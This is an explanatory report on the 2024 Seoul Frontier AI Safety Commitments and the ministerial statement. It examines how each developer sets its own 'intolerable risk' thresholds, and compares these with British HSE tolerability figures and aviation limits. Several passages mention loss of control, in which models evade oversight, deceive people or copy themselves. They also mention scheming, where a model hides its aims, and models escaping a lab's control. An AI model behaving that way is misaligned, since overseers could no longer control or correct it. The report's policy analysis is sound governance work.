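# What "intolerable risk" means in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

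## What companies and governments promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about the most capable AI models. Sixteen AI developers agreed to them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea hosted together. Each developer promised to publish a "safety framework" before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the developer would assess severe risks from its models and keep them within limits. The companies would decide in advance at what point a severe risk becomes "intolerable". If they could not keep a model's risk below that point, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

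The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed their own statement. They planned to identify the point at which the risks from advanced models become severe, which is a different question from whether anyone should take those risks.

### The summit

Seoul was the second meeting in a series. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU issued a declaration calling for cooperation on AI safety. The UK and the US announced AI safety institutes there, government bodies set up to study and test advanced models. The participants also launched an international scientific report on the risks, and its interim version came out shortly before the Seoul meeting.

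In *The AI Seoul Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson describe the second meeting as a "mini summit" with lower attendance and somewhat less press coverage than Bletchley. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a video meeting of heads of government on 21 May, and technology ministers met in person the next day. The hosts had widened the agenda from safety to include innovation and inclusivity. Allen and Adamson see some merit in the complaint that this diluted what had made Bletchley unusual. French officials told them that the Paris summit would go further, with safety as only one of five topics.

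On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU also issued a Seoul Declaration, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) gives in full. It mentions the companies' promises once. The leaders "note" them, a diplomatic term for acknowledging something without endorsing it. Elsewhere they "support" work on safety institutes and "welcome" an agreement on safety science.

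### Who signed

Nine of the first sixteen signatories had their headquarters in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The rest were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and, from the United Arab Emirates, the technology group G42 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a research body.

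Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. They were the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). That made twenty signatories, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose app had just caused a sharp fall in Nvidia's share price, had not signed.

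The promises cover only "frontier AI", which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Because the definition is relative, a model that qualified in May 2024 stops qualifying once better models appear. The promises may not cover any models from a signatory that builds only small ones.

### Risk, mitigation and threshold

Both Seoul documents rely on a few terms from ordinary risk management. A risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. For example, a school bus on a mountain road could go over the edge, and the fall could kill everyone aboard. Winter ice makes this accident more likely but hardly changes its severity.

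The school can fit winter tyres, grit the road and tell the driver to go slowly. These are mitigations, measures that lower the risk. The risk that remains is the residual risk, which never reaches zero while the bus runs. A threshold is a limit the school sets in advance, so that nobody has to decide what to do while children are waiting for the bus. The school might decide that the bus stays in the garage if the road is icy and the gritting lorry has not come.

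"Severe" describes the size of a harm, while "intolerable" is a judgment that the risk is too great to run. A school might cancel its buses in freezing weather but not in July, even though a fatal crash would be just as terrible in either season, because a crash is less likely in July. The temperature alone doesn't determine when the risk is intolerable. Someone has to decide how small the chance of a crash must be before the children may board.

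One possible harm from AI models is an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help. Mitigations include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, and guarding its weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model.

### What the companies promised

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out three outcomes and, under them, eight numbered paragraphs. In plain words they come to this:

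| Outcome | Paragraph | What each company undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manage the risks | I | Assess risks across a model's life: before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the mitigations work, and the results of outside tests. |
| | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and watch how close a model comes to them. |
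| | III | Explain how it will choose and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or securing its weights. |
| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to and including not developing or deploying it. |
| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this, and draw on and add to the emerging science and standards. |
| 2. Be accountable | VI | Keep to paragraphs I to V, with internal rules, named roles and enough resources. |
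| 3. Be transparent | VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out the promises, with exceptions for information that would raise the risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Share more detail with trusted bodies, including its home government. |
| | VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework. |

Paragraphs II and IV deal with intolerable risk. The others cover the evidence for judging a risk intolerable, who is responsible for that judgement, and who gets to see it.

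In a preamble, the companies also say they will attack their own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), protect unreleased weights against thieves and insiders, reward outsiders who report flaws, and help users recognise AI-generated images and sound. The preamble allows a company to change its approach as the science changes, provided it tells the public and gives its reasons.

The wording gives companies discretion at several points. "As appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs, and in paragraph II it qualifies the advice companies should take from their home governments. Paragraph VIII commits companies to explain how, "if at all", outside bodies are involved, so a company can satisfy it by reporting that none are.

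The text provides for no inspector or penalty. If the promises work, they do so through publication, because anyone can compare a company's conduct with its own written limits. In the UK government's press release announcing the agreement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, said he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report, also welcomed them there, but thought that a voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Publication also provides no check on a company that publishes nothing, and by December 2025 only twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework for severe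 risks, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the research non-profit METR.

A few signatories had already published much the same kind of document as the Seoul text asks for. Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework that December. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's version four days before the summit. In the press release, Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, called the commitments a step towards wider use of practices like OpenAI's own.

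Some who welcomed the agreement wanted more than sixteen separate documents. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, called in the same release for international agreement on the "red lines" beyond which AI development would become unacceptably dangerous, and was glad that many parties had agreed to set such lines out. Each company had agreed to draw a line, but they had not agreed where any line should lie. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, noted at the time that there was no common and precise definition. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, asked for thresholds to be "interoperable" so that one company's limit would protect people elsewhere too. The eight paragraphs do not require that, so one company could stop at a point that a rival goes past, and both would have kept their commitments.

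### What the ministers promised

The ministers who met on 22 May signed a different document, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Its signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, France, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Chile. China sent representatives to the discussions but did not sign, although a Chinese company had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

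In the statement, the ministers recognise that governments have a role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions, and reaffirm the "particular responsibility of developers" for the safety of what they build. They plan to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the level at which a model's risk would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. They aim to develop proposals for consideration before the Paris summit.

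These verbs are soft. The UK government's press release on the statement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, is firmer, describing countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own text does not bind anyone to produce a threshold, and it gives no number or formula to start from. It does list factors to weigh: a model's capabilities, limitations and propensities, the safeguards around it and how well they resist attack, its likely uses and misuses, the setting in which people use it, and its reach. Propensities are what a model tends to do, which may not include everything it can do.

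The ministers went further than the companies in one respect. The eight paragraphs name no particular danger. The statement describes two.

The ministers agreed that severe risks could arise if a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. They recalled the treaties that ban both kinds of weapon, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. Such agreements also bear on the companies' commitments, because paragraph II asks that thresholds align with international agreements to which a company's home government belongs. The treaties give no guidance, however, on how much a chatbot may raise the odds that somebody builds one of these weapons.

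The other is loss of control, where a model has the ability or tendency to evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. The ministers were less sure about this risk and called for more empirical data on highly "agentic" models, which carry out long tasks on their own.

The statement names two dangers that could pose severe risks, but it does not present the list as complete. It leaves out cyberattacks, which the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all covered by the autumn of 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

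### Who was to draw which line

Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, co-chaired the ministers' session with Lee Jong-Ho, the Korean science minister. In the second press release she linked the two promises, saying that companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models" and that countries "will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

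In Donelan's division of labour, governments would decide when a model is dangerous enough that its developer must act, and companies would decide when a model must not be released. A model can cross the first threshold without crossing the second if mitigations reduce its remaining risk enough. Companies, advised by governments, would decide how much reduction is enough, and therefore which risks count as "intolerable". Donelan's summary mentions only release, but paragraph IV of the commitments also covers developing a model. This matters for dangers that can arise before release, such as theft of the weights or a model escaping control inside the laboratory.

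The companies had promised their frameworks by the Paris summit, and the ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the same meeting. A company that kept to the schedule therefore had to start setting its own threshold before the ministers had agreed where severe risk began.

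## What the text fixes and what it leaves to each developer

Under paragraphs II, III and IV of the commitments, a company promises to set risk thresholds, to explain how it will keep its models within them, and to stop if it cannot. The company chooses the thresholds itself. Several clauses appear to restrict that choice, but how much they do depends on their exact wording.

Paragraph II opens with a promise to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", but does not specify who would deem them so. Two days after the signing, lawyers at the firm Freshfields wrote in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) that the risks would be "deemed by it", meaning the company, to be intolerable. Paragraph IV supports their reading, because a company may go ahead if "they assess that residual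 risks would stay below the thresholds". In the call for submissions to its *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, held in November 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute described the thresholds as points above which AI would impose "intolerable risk on society". The company therefore judges whether a risk borne by society is intolerable.

"Adequately" requires a second judgement. A mitigation is adequate if it brings a risk down to a tolerable level, so the sentence is nearly circular: a severe risk is intolerable unless the company has reduced it enough to make it tolerable. Paragraph III, on choosing mitigations "to keep risks within defined thresholds", does not resolve this, because it sets no standard for how reliably a model must refuse a dangerous request or how skilled a thief the security must keep out.

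The word "threshold" is also used in two ways. In paragraph II it means the point at which a risk would be intolerable without mitigation, while in paragraph IV it means the limit on the risk that remains after mitigation. A threshold stated as something a model can do fits the first use but not the second. If the threshold is "can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent", filters may lower the risk by blocking nearly every such request, but the underlying model can still do it and so remains over the threshold. The company therefore has to decide separately how good the filters must be before it may proceed.

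### Level, domain and reasoning

Each company therefore has to settle how much risk is too much, which dangers count, and by what reasoning it reaches its answers.

A complete limit on risk has two parts, a size of harm and a likelihood, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of a thousand deaths. The commitments specify neither, so a signatory could set the likelihood at one in a million or one in ten, or define only one of the two parts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' documents, gave OpenAI half marks on one criterion because OpenAI had defined the size of a "severe" harm but had not tied its thresholds to that definition.

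The text gives only hints about which dangers developers should consider. Paragraph I mentions "foreseeable use and misuse", so a company can hardly ignore malicious users. The text does not mention weapons or loss of control, the two dangers that ministers named the next day. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses disappointment that the commitments also omit "scheming", in which a model pursues aims that it hides from its developers, and the risks of a laboratory using its own models internally. A signatory could leave out scheming and internal use and still have a threshold for every risk it chose to call severe.

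A company might set its threshold by comparing the risk with what people accept from aircraft or dams, by weighing expected deaths against expected benefits, or by copying a rival. Paragraphs II to IV do not mention benefits, so they neither allow nor forbid a company to trade them against lives.

### The clauses that seem to narrow the choice

Under the first two sentences of paragraph II, companies *will* set thresholds and *will* assess whether a model has breached them. The thresholds *should* then meet four conditions, and a footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

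Companies should define their thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". A company that consults nobody would not meet this commitment, but a company may choose whom to consult and disregard their advice. A footnote defines the home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. The text therefore gives Kenya's government no consultative role, even if an American company's model could help start an epidemic that kills Kenyans. *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a menu of voluntary practices that the UK government published just before the Bletchley summit, justified wide consultation on the grounds that these thresholds often concern harms that companies impose on the rest of society. The Seoul text does not include this reason.

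Thresholds should also align with the international agreements that a company's home government has joined. This condition has more substance than the others because, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out, the regimes against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines treat some risks as categorically intolerable, to be prohibited rather than managed. A company could not publish a threshold that allowed it to knowingly help make a nerve agent. But the treaties address states that make or hold weapons, not software that makes somebody else's attempt slightly more likely to succeed. The applicable treaties also depend on the home government. Canada and France have joined the mine ban treaty, while the United States, China and South Korea have not. No comparable treaty covers a model that escapes its developer's control.

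The other two conditions concern what a company publishes. It should explain "how thresholds were decided upon", so publishing only a number is not enough. But a company can explain how it chose a threshold without showing that the choice was right, for example by saying that its board voted for it after a discussion. The company should also give specific examples of situations in which its models would pose intolerable risk, which readers can understand without following a risk calculation. But the examples may all be far above the threshold, where everybody would agree, and need not include a close case, which would help readers much more in seeing where the threshold is.

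The second sentence of the footnote on thresholds reads, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A company that promises only to stop when things become "too dangerous" would probably not meet this standard. The footnote does not specify who must be able to make the assessment, so a company that keeps its tests secret can claim that it can do so itself. The UK government's 2023 menu was stricter, calling for tests concrete enough that different observers, given the same information, would agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold. According to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), thresholds should be verifiable by outsiders and enforceable by governments, neither of which the Seoul footnote calls for.

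Under the first sentence of the footnote, companies may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, "and/or other relevant risk factors". This seems to allow any sensible threshold. One company may therefore stop at a test score and another at an estimated number of deaths, and it is hard to tell which would stop sooner. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants in discussions around the Paris summit raised this problem of translating between kinds of threshold. Koessler and colleagues (2024), in a paper with the same main title, write that it is unclear whether capability thresholds, the kind companies have favoured, keep risk to an acceptable level.

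### A company with an absurd limit

A hypothetical signatory, Highbar, illustrates how much these conditions achieve together. Its headquarters are in a country that has joined the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and it wants to keep its commitments without ever having to stop developing or deploying a model. Its framework might look like this.

| What the commitments call for | What Highbar publishes | Breach? |
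|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | A risk is intolerable if, after safeguards, a model is more likely than not to kill a billion people within a year | No |
| Monitoring of how close a model is | An annual estimate by a panel that Highbar hires | No |
| Input from trusted actors | Comments from two professors and a ministry, none of which changed the limit | No |
| Alignment with international agreements | A statement that Highbar supports both weapons conventions | Arguably |
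| An explanation | The board wanted a figure above the toll of any known pandemic, and feared that a lower one would delay products | No |
| Specific examples | A model that gives any user a working recipe for a virus that would kill a billion people | No |
| A breach that it is possible to assess | The panel's estimate either exceeds 50 per cent or does not | No |
| Mitigations and processes | Refusal training, locked servers, and a halt if the estimate exceeds 50 per cent | No |

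The treaty condition is the hardest for Highbar to meet. Its limit of a billion deaths would let it release a model that would probably help terrorists kill a million people with a virus, which is difficult to reconcile with a convention meant to keep such weapons out of the world. Highbar can answer this objection by adding one sentence that requires its models to refuse to help with biological or chemical weapons, without saying how often the refusals must work. The limit would stay at a billion deaths for cyberattacks, escaped models and everything else.

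A critic could point to the preamble, where companies undertake to develop their models "responsibly", which Highbar plainly does not do. But the phrase continues "in accordance with the following voluntary commitments", which refers back to the paragraphs that Highbar has just satisfied. Paragraph V also requires Highbar to take emerging best practice into account, but it can do that by reading and citing its rivals' frameworks while keeping its own number.

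A much more careful company could do worse on the same test. If it refused to accept more than a one-in-a-million chance of ten deaths, but published no examples and could not estimate so small a probability, it would miss two of the conditions, while Highbar has arguably missed one.

The best defence of the text is that Highbar would probably never dare to publish such a framework, because its explanation and examples would make the absurdity obvious, and newspapers, customers and its own staff would object. This is a good reason to value those two conditions, but they offer less protection against a limit that is ten times too loose and written in technical language. The Effective Altruism Forum post warned in 2024 that few people were checking what the existing frameworks said, so a company might publish a basically meaningless one without anybody noticing. Its author still thought the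 pledge close to the best available, because the position of a threshold is crucial but hard to evaluate or to write into a commitment.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical consequences this weakness had by July 2026. The paper found that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification, and often relied on private tests that outsiders could not check. A company could therefore defend a fast release while claiming to meet much the same commitments as a stricter competitor, which would then come under pressure to relax its own standards. The paper proposes a common minimum that each company could exceed.

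### The promise to stop

Paragraph IV contains the document's most quoted promise. If a developer has no way of bringing a model's risks under its thresholds, it undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes this as "a strong pre-commitment" that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure.

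The promise is strongly worded. Most of paragraph IV concerns processes that companies "intend to follow", and this is the only part where they "commit" to an outcome. The promise also covers development, so a company cannot wait until release to consider it. According to *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), this means a company should be able to describe how it will monitor capabilities and risks during training. Choosing any threshold early also has some value. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that safety decisions may become more ad hoc without predefined thresholds.

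But the company promises to stop only if *R*, its estimate of the risk left after mitigation, reaches its threshold *T* and it has no way of bringing *R* down. The company both sets *T* and estimates *R*. Highbar makes this promise in the same words as a company whose *T* is a million times lower, but it can avoid stopping by setting *T* high. A company with a respectable *T* can still avoid stopping by underestimating *R*. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* warns that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a threshold, "whether intentionally or unintentionally". The strength of the pre-commitment therefore differs from company to company, and readers cannot judge it from the text alone.

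### Which models, and for how long

Even a sensible limit applies only to "frontier" models, which are defined relative to the most advanced ones, so models drop out of the definition as better ones appear. Suppose the leading company builds a model that can help a beginner make a dangerous virus, and protects it as promised. A year later, a slower signatory builds a model with the same ability, but the leader now has a better one. On a strict reading, the slower company's model is not at the frontier and none of the Commitments' eight paragraphs applies to it, although the virus is just as dangerous. If the slower company's safeguards are weaker, its model may be more useful to a terrorist than the leader's original model.

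The UK government's 2023 definition of frontier AI was almost the same, but it referred to "today's most advanced models", which could be read as fixing the bar at the best models of October 2023. The Seoul text dropped "today's". Whether a company's models met the definition was a practical question, since the AI Safety Institute's call for submissions included a question about the difficulties of companies "yet to produce a frontier AI system". Its staff evidently expected some signatories to be in that position.

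Thresholds can also change over time, because under the preamble companies' approaches "may evolve" with the science, provided they tell the public and give reasons. Some such provision is necessary, since nobody in 2024 knew how to measure these risks well, and a company that learns its threshold is too loose should be free to tighten it. The same provision also lets a company loosen its threshold. The company must disclose the change, but it need not give advance notice or get anyone's agreement, so Highbar's more cautious rivals could raise their limits the week before a model was due to cross them. A company can also drop a risk from its policy altogether. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic's February 2026 policy no longer included the cyberattack category, for which an earlier version had put off setting a threshold.

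### Why the wording is so open

No drafter or official appears to have explained in public why the text contains no limit. On 23 May 2024 Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister, reported on the summit to Parliament. In the House of Commons debate *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the opposition's Chris Bryant asked whether companies were "still marking their own homework". Bhatti replied that the agreements were voluntary and that the government would legislate "when the time is right", but he did not say why companies should set the limits themselves. When Computer Weekly asked his department whether voluntary promises were enough, a spokesperson answered that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*).

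Bhatti may have expected somebody else to fill the gap. In his opening statement he said that companies would define the thresholds, with outside input, and release them before the Paris summit. The transcript later has him telling another MP that the thresholds "will be divined at the AI action summit in France", presumably a mishearing of "defined". If so, he had either confused the companies' thresholds with those that ministers hoped to develop, or believed that the summit would settle both. By January 2026 there was still no authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds for severe risk, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

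Several people have offered reasons that could explain why the commitments set no shared numerical threshold. In the UK government's press release, the Korean minister Lee Jong-Ho said the companies had established the commitments "in collaboration with" the two governments, so the companies had some say in the wording. In the same release, Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, praised the commitments' flexibility as the technology changes. Singer's 2025 article for the Carnegie Endowment, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, presents the commitments as a way to get companies to identify their own red lines, and as a minimum that does not replace regulation. Singer also reports that the creators had approached Chinese companies before the summit because they thought it critical to win them over. A shared number would have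 given every company something specific to object to.

These reasons make the openness understandable, but they are inferences. The British side clearly already had a more exact model. Its 2023 menu included the test of agreement between observers and suggested that companies adopt criteria for accepting risk, such as reducing it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". It also suggested lower buffer thresholds, so that a company would act before a model crossed the one that mattered. The menu was explicitly non-binding. Before its November 2024 conference, the AI Safety Institute was still inviting papers on how to validate the companies' thresholds, and its list of topics included "Who should set thresholds and why?"

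## When a severe risk becomes intolerable

A risk is intolerable when someone, applying some standard, judges it too great to run. That judgment depends on how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, what likelihood is too high for a harm of that size, and who decides. The Seoul commitments leave the last two to each company.

A hypothetical dam above a town would kill 2,000 people if it burst, and engineers put the chance of that happening this winter at one in 5,000. The residents and the water company might well disagree about whether to empty the reservoir. Better measurements would not settle the disagreement, because it would be about how much risk is tolerable.

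### Severe, catastrophic, detectable, unacceptable

"Catastrophic", like "severe", describes the size of a harm. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

An effect can be detectable without being intolerable. If students with a chatbot finished a laboratory exercise two per cent faster than students without one, a large enough trial would find a statistically significant difference, but that difference would hardly change anybody's chance of making a weapon. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue that thresholds should not be so low that any detectable effect crosses them, since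 this would discourage companies from measuring carefully. They want developers to treat a small effect as a reason to investigate further. A risk can also be intolerable even if no trial could measure it. Many people would think a one in 100,000 chance of an engineered epidemic far too high, for example.

"Unacceptable" comes closest in meaning to "intolerable", and many writers use the two interchangeably. In the EU's AI Act, "unacceptable risk" is a category for AI systems that the law prohibits, so legislators have already decided which risks are unacceptable. British safety regulators distinguish the two words, because they hold that a risk can be tolerable without being acceptable.

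The Berkeley paper blurs the difference between severe and intolerable risks. It defines intolerable risks as risks of "severe harm to public safety, human rights" and several other things, and lists the ways such harm could come about. The definition does not mention likelihood, so on a literal reading every severe risk is intolerable, however unlikely. Later, the paper identifies intolerable levels by considering both likelihood and impact, which is much closer to what a company needs to set a threshold.

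### The British idea of a tolerable risk

The British distinction grew out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. He thought the judgement should rest on public opinion, but that the public had too little information to judge. HSE responded in 1988 with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, which it revised in 1992.

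HSE explained that tolerating a risk means being willing to live with it for the sake of certain benefits, in the confidence that somebody is controlling it properly. People who tolerate a risk still want it watched and, where possible, reduced, whereas they will take an acceptable risk "pretty well as it is".

HSE sorts risks into three regions. In the top region the risk is unacceptable, and the operator must reduce it or stop. In the bottom region, which HSE calls broadly acceptable, the regulator does not usually ask for more precautions because the risk is so small. Between them is the tolerable region, where an activity may go ahead only if the operator has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

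Under this principle, an operator must pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a factory has 100 workers, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year. On average, one worker would die every twenty years. New guards on the machines would halve the risk, preventing one death every forty years. HSE's 2001 general framework for hazards, *Reducing risks, protecting people*, valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the guards are worth about £25,000 a year.

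If they cost £20,000 a year, the factory must fit them, and at £40,000 it probably still must, because the principle is designed to favour safety. At £2 million it could refuse. HSE expects an operator to spend proportionately more on reducing a risk the closer it is to the top region.

### HSE's figures and the reasons for them

HSE put numbers on the boundaries for risks of death. The first three rows give one person's chance of dying in a year, and the last gives the yearly chance of a large accident.

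| Boundary | Figure per year | HSE's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a worker | 1 in 1,000 | About the highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| Limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Ten times stricter than for workers, and about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| Top of the broadly acceptable region | 1 in 1,000,000 | Very small beside the other risks of life, and about the same as the risk of electrocution at home |
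| Limit for an accident that kills 50 people or more | 1 in 5,000 | Based on the risk that ministers had found just tolerable at Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames |

A working group under HSE's director general drew up the first three figures. Its members included the director of the National Radiological Protection Board and the chairman of a chemicals company. HSE invited comments and had heard from 24 organisations and individuals by July 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament.

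The figures then came up at another public inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point. Michael Barnes, the lawyer in charge, suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 for members of the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large plants in any industry, but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, which HSE thought could broadly meet it.

The 50-death figure has a more political origin. HSE had studied how likely the installations at Canvey Island were to cause a major accident affecting people living nearby. After Parliament discussed the reports and the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE later generalised that decision into a criterion, which it warns applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit dangers such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

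All these figures rest largely on the risks people already put up with, which is weak evidence of what they ought to put up with. A miner may have taken a dangerous job because there was no other work nearby. HSE does not treat the figures as rigid, and says that the limits for individuals "rarely bite" because the risk in most industries is much lower. In 1999/2000 a British construction worker's risk of death at work was about 1 in 21,000, roughly a twentieth of the limit. In June 2025 HSE said that it was moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

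HSE can also find a risk intolerable without calculating it. In 1967 Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily, because workers' exposure to it was so hard to control. This part of the framework may fit frontier AI better than the figures do, because a developer with no credible estimate of a risk may still know that it has no safeguard it trusts.

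### Aviation's one in a billion

American aviation uses a far smaller number for a narrower kind of event. Koessler and colleagues, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the Federal Aviation Administration's limit on failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely, which is a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour. If airlines flew 50 million hours in a year, a failure with exactly that probability would happen about once every twenty years.

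An AI company could not simply adopt this figure. One flight-hour is much like another, but the risk from an hour of a model's use depends on whether it is helping a child with homework or helping a terrorist. Engineers can also list most of the ways an aircraft system might fail and estimate how often each occurs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that risk assessment in the nuclear and aerospace industries depends on being able to specify and bound failures in this way, which nobody can yet do for general-purpose models in open-ended settings. People who try to misuse a model make the task harder still, because they can try another prompt when it refuses.

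Geography is another difficulty. The US nuclear regulator considers the risk to individuals within one mile of a power station and to the population within 50 miles, but a model's users and victims may be anywhere. Koessler and colleagues note that the evidence is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them.

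Other industries have also had to work with uncertain estimates. HSE could not fully quantify human error in nuclear power stations, but it argued that, with good design, such errors would raise the chance of a large release of radioactivity by less than a factor of ten. A similar bound seems hard to justify for a model whose users keep finding abilities that its developers missed.

A company that wanted to borrow a figure would also have to choose between regulators. Koessler and colleagues report that, under a British criterion for transporting dangerous substances, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable. The equivalent Swiss figure for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. A company could adopt either and truthfully say it follows an established standard.

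AI developers can still follow HSE's approach by naming a harm and a likelihood, giving the comparison they used to set the likelihood, and opening it to criticism. A company that defines its limit as a model capability, as many have preferred to do, still has to explain how much risk that limit allows.

### A remote epidemic and a near-certain fraud

Suppose one model has a one-in-a-million chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. Another model poses no such risk but is almost certain to help criminals steal £5 billion a year from pensioners.

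The epidemic kills an average of one person a year, a loss that HSE's 2001 valuation would put at about £1 million. By this measure the fraud is 5,000 times worse. Many people would still be more afraid of the epidemic, and HSE's figures could support either view. The epidemic adds about one in eight billion to the average person's annual chance of dying, which is far inside the broadly acceptable region. It is also 200 times less likely than the 1 in 5,000 that HSE allows for an accident killing 50 or more.

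But a million deaths is 20,000 times as many as 50. If the permitted likelihood fell in the same proportion, the limit for a million deaths would be one in 100 million a year, and the model's risk would be 100 times that. The risk is therefore either trivial or intolerable, depending on how one extends a rule about chemical plants to a disaster it was not written to cover.

HSE recognises that society may refuse some risks because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood", but it does not say which consequences those are. Taken literally, the principle would rule out many activities, since almost all have some chance of contributing to a disaster.

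Reversibility is a better reason to treat the two models differently. The developer could withdraw the fraud model after a month and compensate the victims, but nobody could undo an epidemic. HSE's approach calls for stricter measures where harm is irreversible. Likelihood counts more heavily against the fraud model, because the pensioners face an almost certain loss and receive nothing in return. A company could reasonably find both risks intolerable, the fraud because it is almost certain and the epidemic because it is irreversible. If the company compared only expected losses, it would identify only the fraud.

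### One model, released in two ways

A model has the same abilities whether a company offers it through an interface it controls or publishes the weights so that anybody can run a copy. Through the interface, the company can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts.

The way a company releases a model can determine whether the risk is intolerable. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to get a model's help with a weapon, and that one in 100,000 of those who get help goes on to kill 50 people or more. If the company offers the model only through an interface that blocks 99 requests in 100, ten people get help, and the chance of an attack is about 1 in 10,000 a year. If the company publishes the weights, people can retrain the model to stop refusing, and all 1,000 may get help, which would raise the chance to 1 in 100. Under a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, the company may offer the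 interface but must not publish the weights.

It is therefore misleading to call a model intolerable without saying how people will access it. The wording that the UK and Republic of Korea governments published lets companies define thresholds by safeguards and deployment context as well as by capabilities. A company that does so has to make a new judgement whenever it changes how it releases the model.

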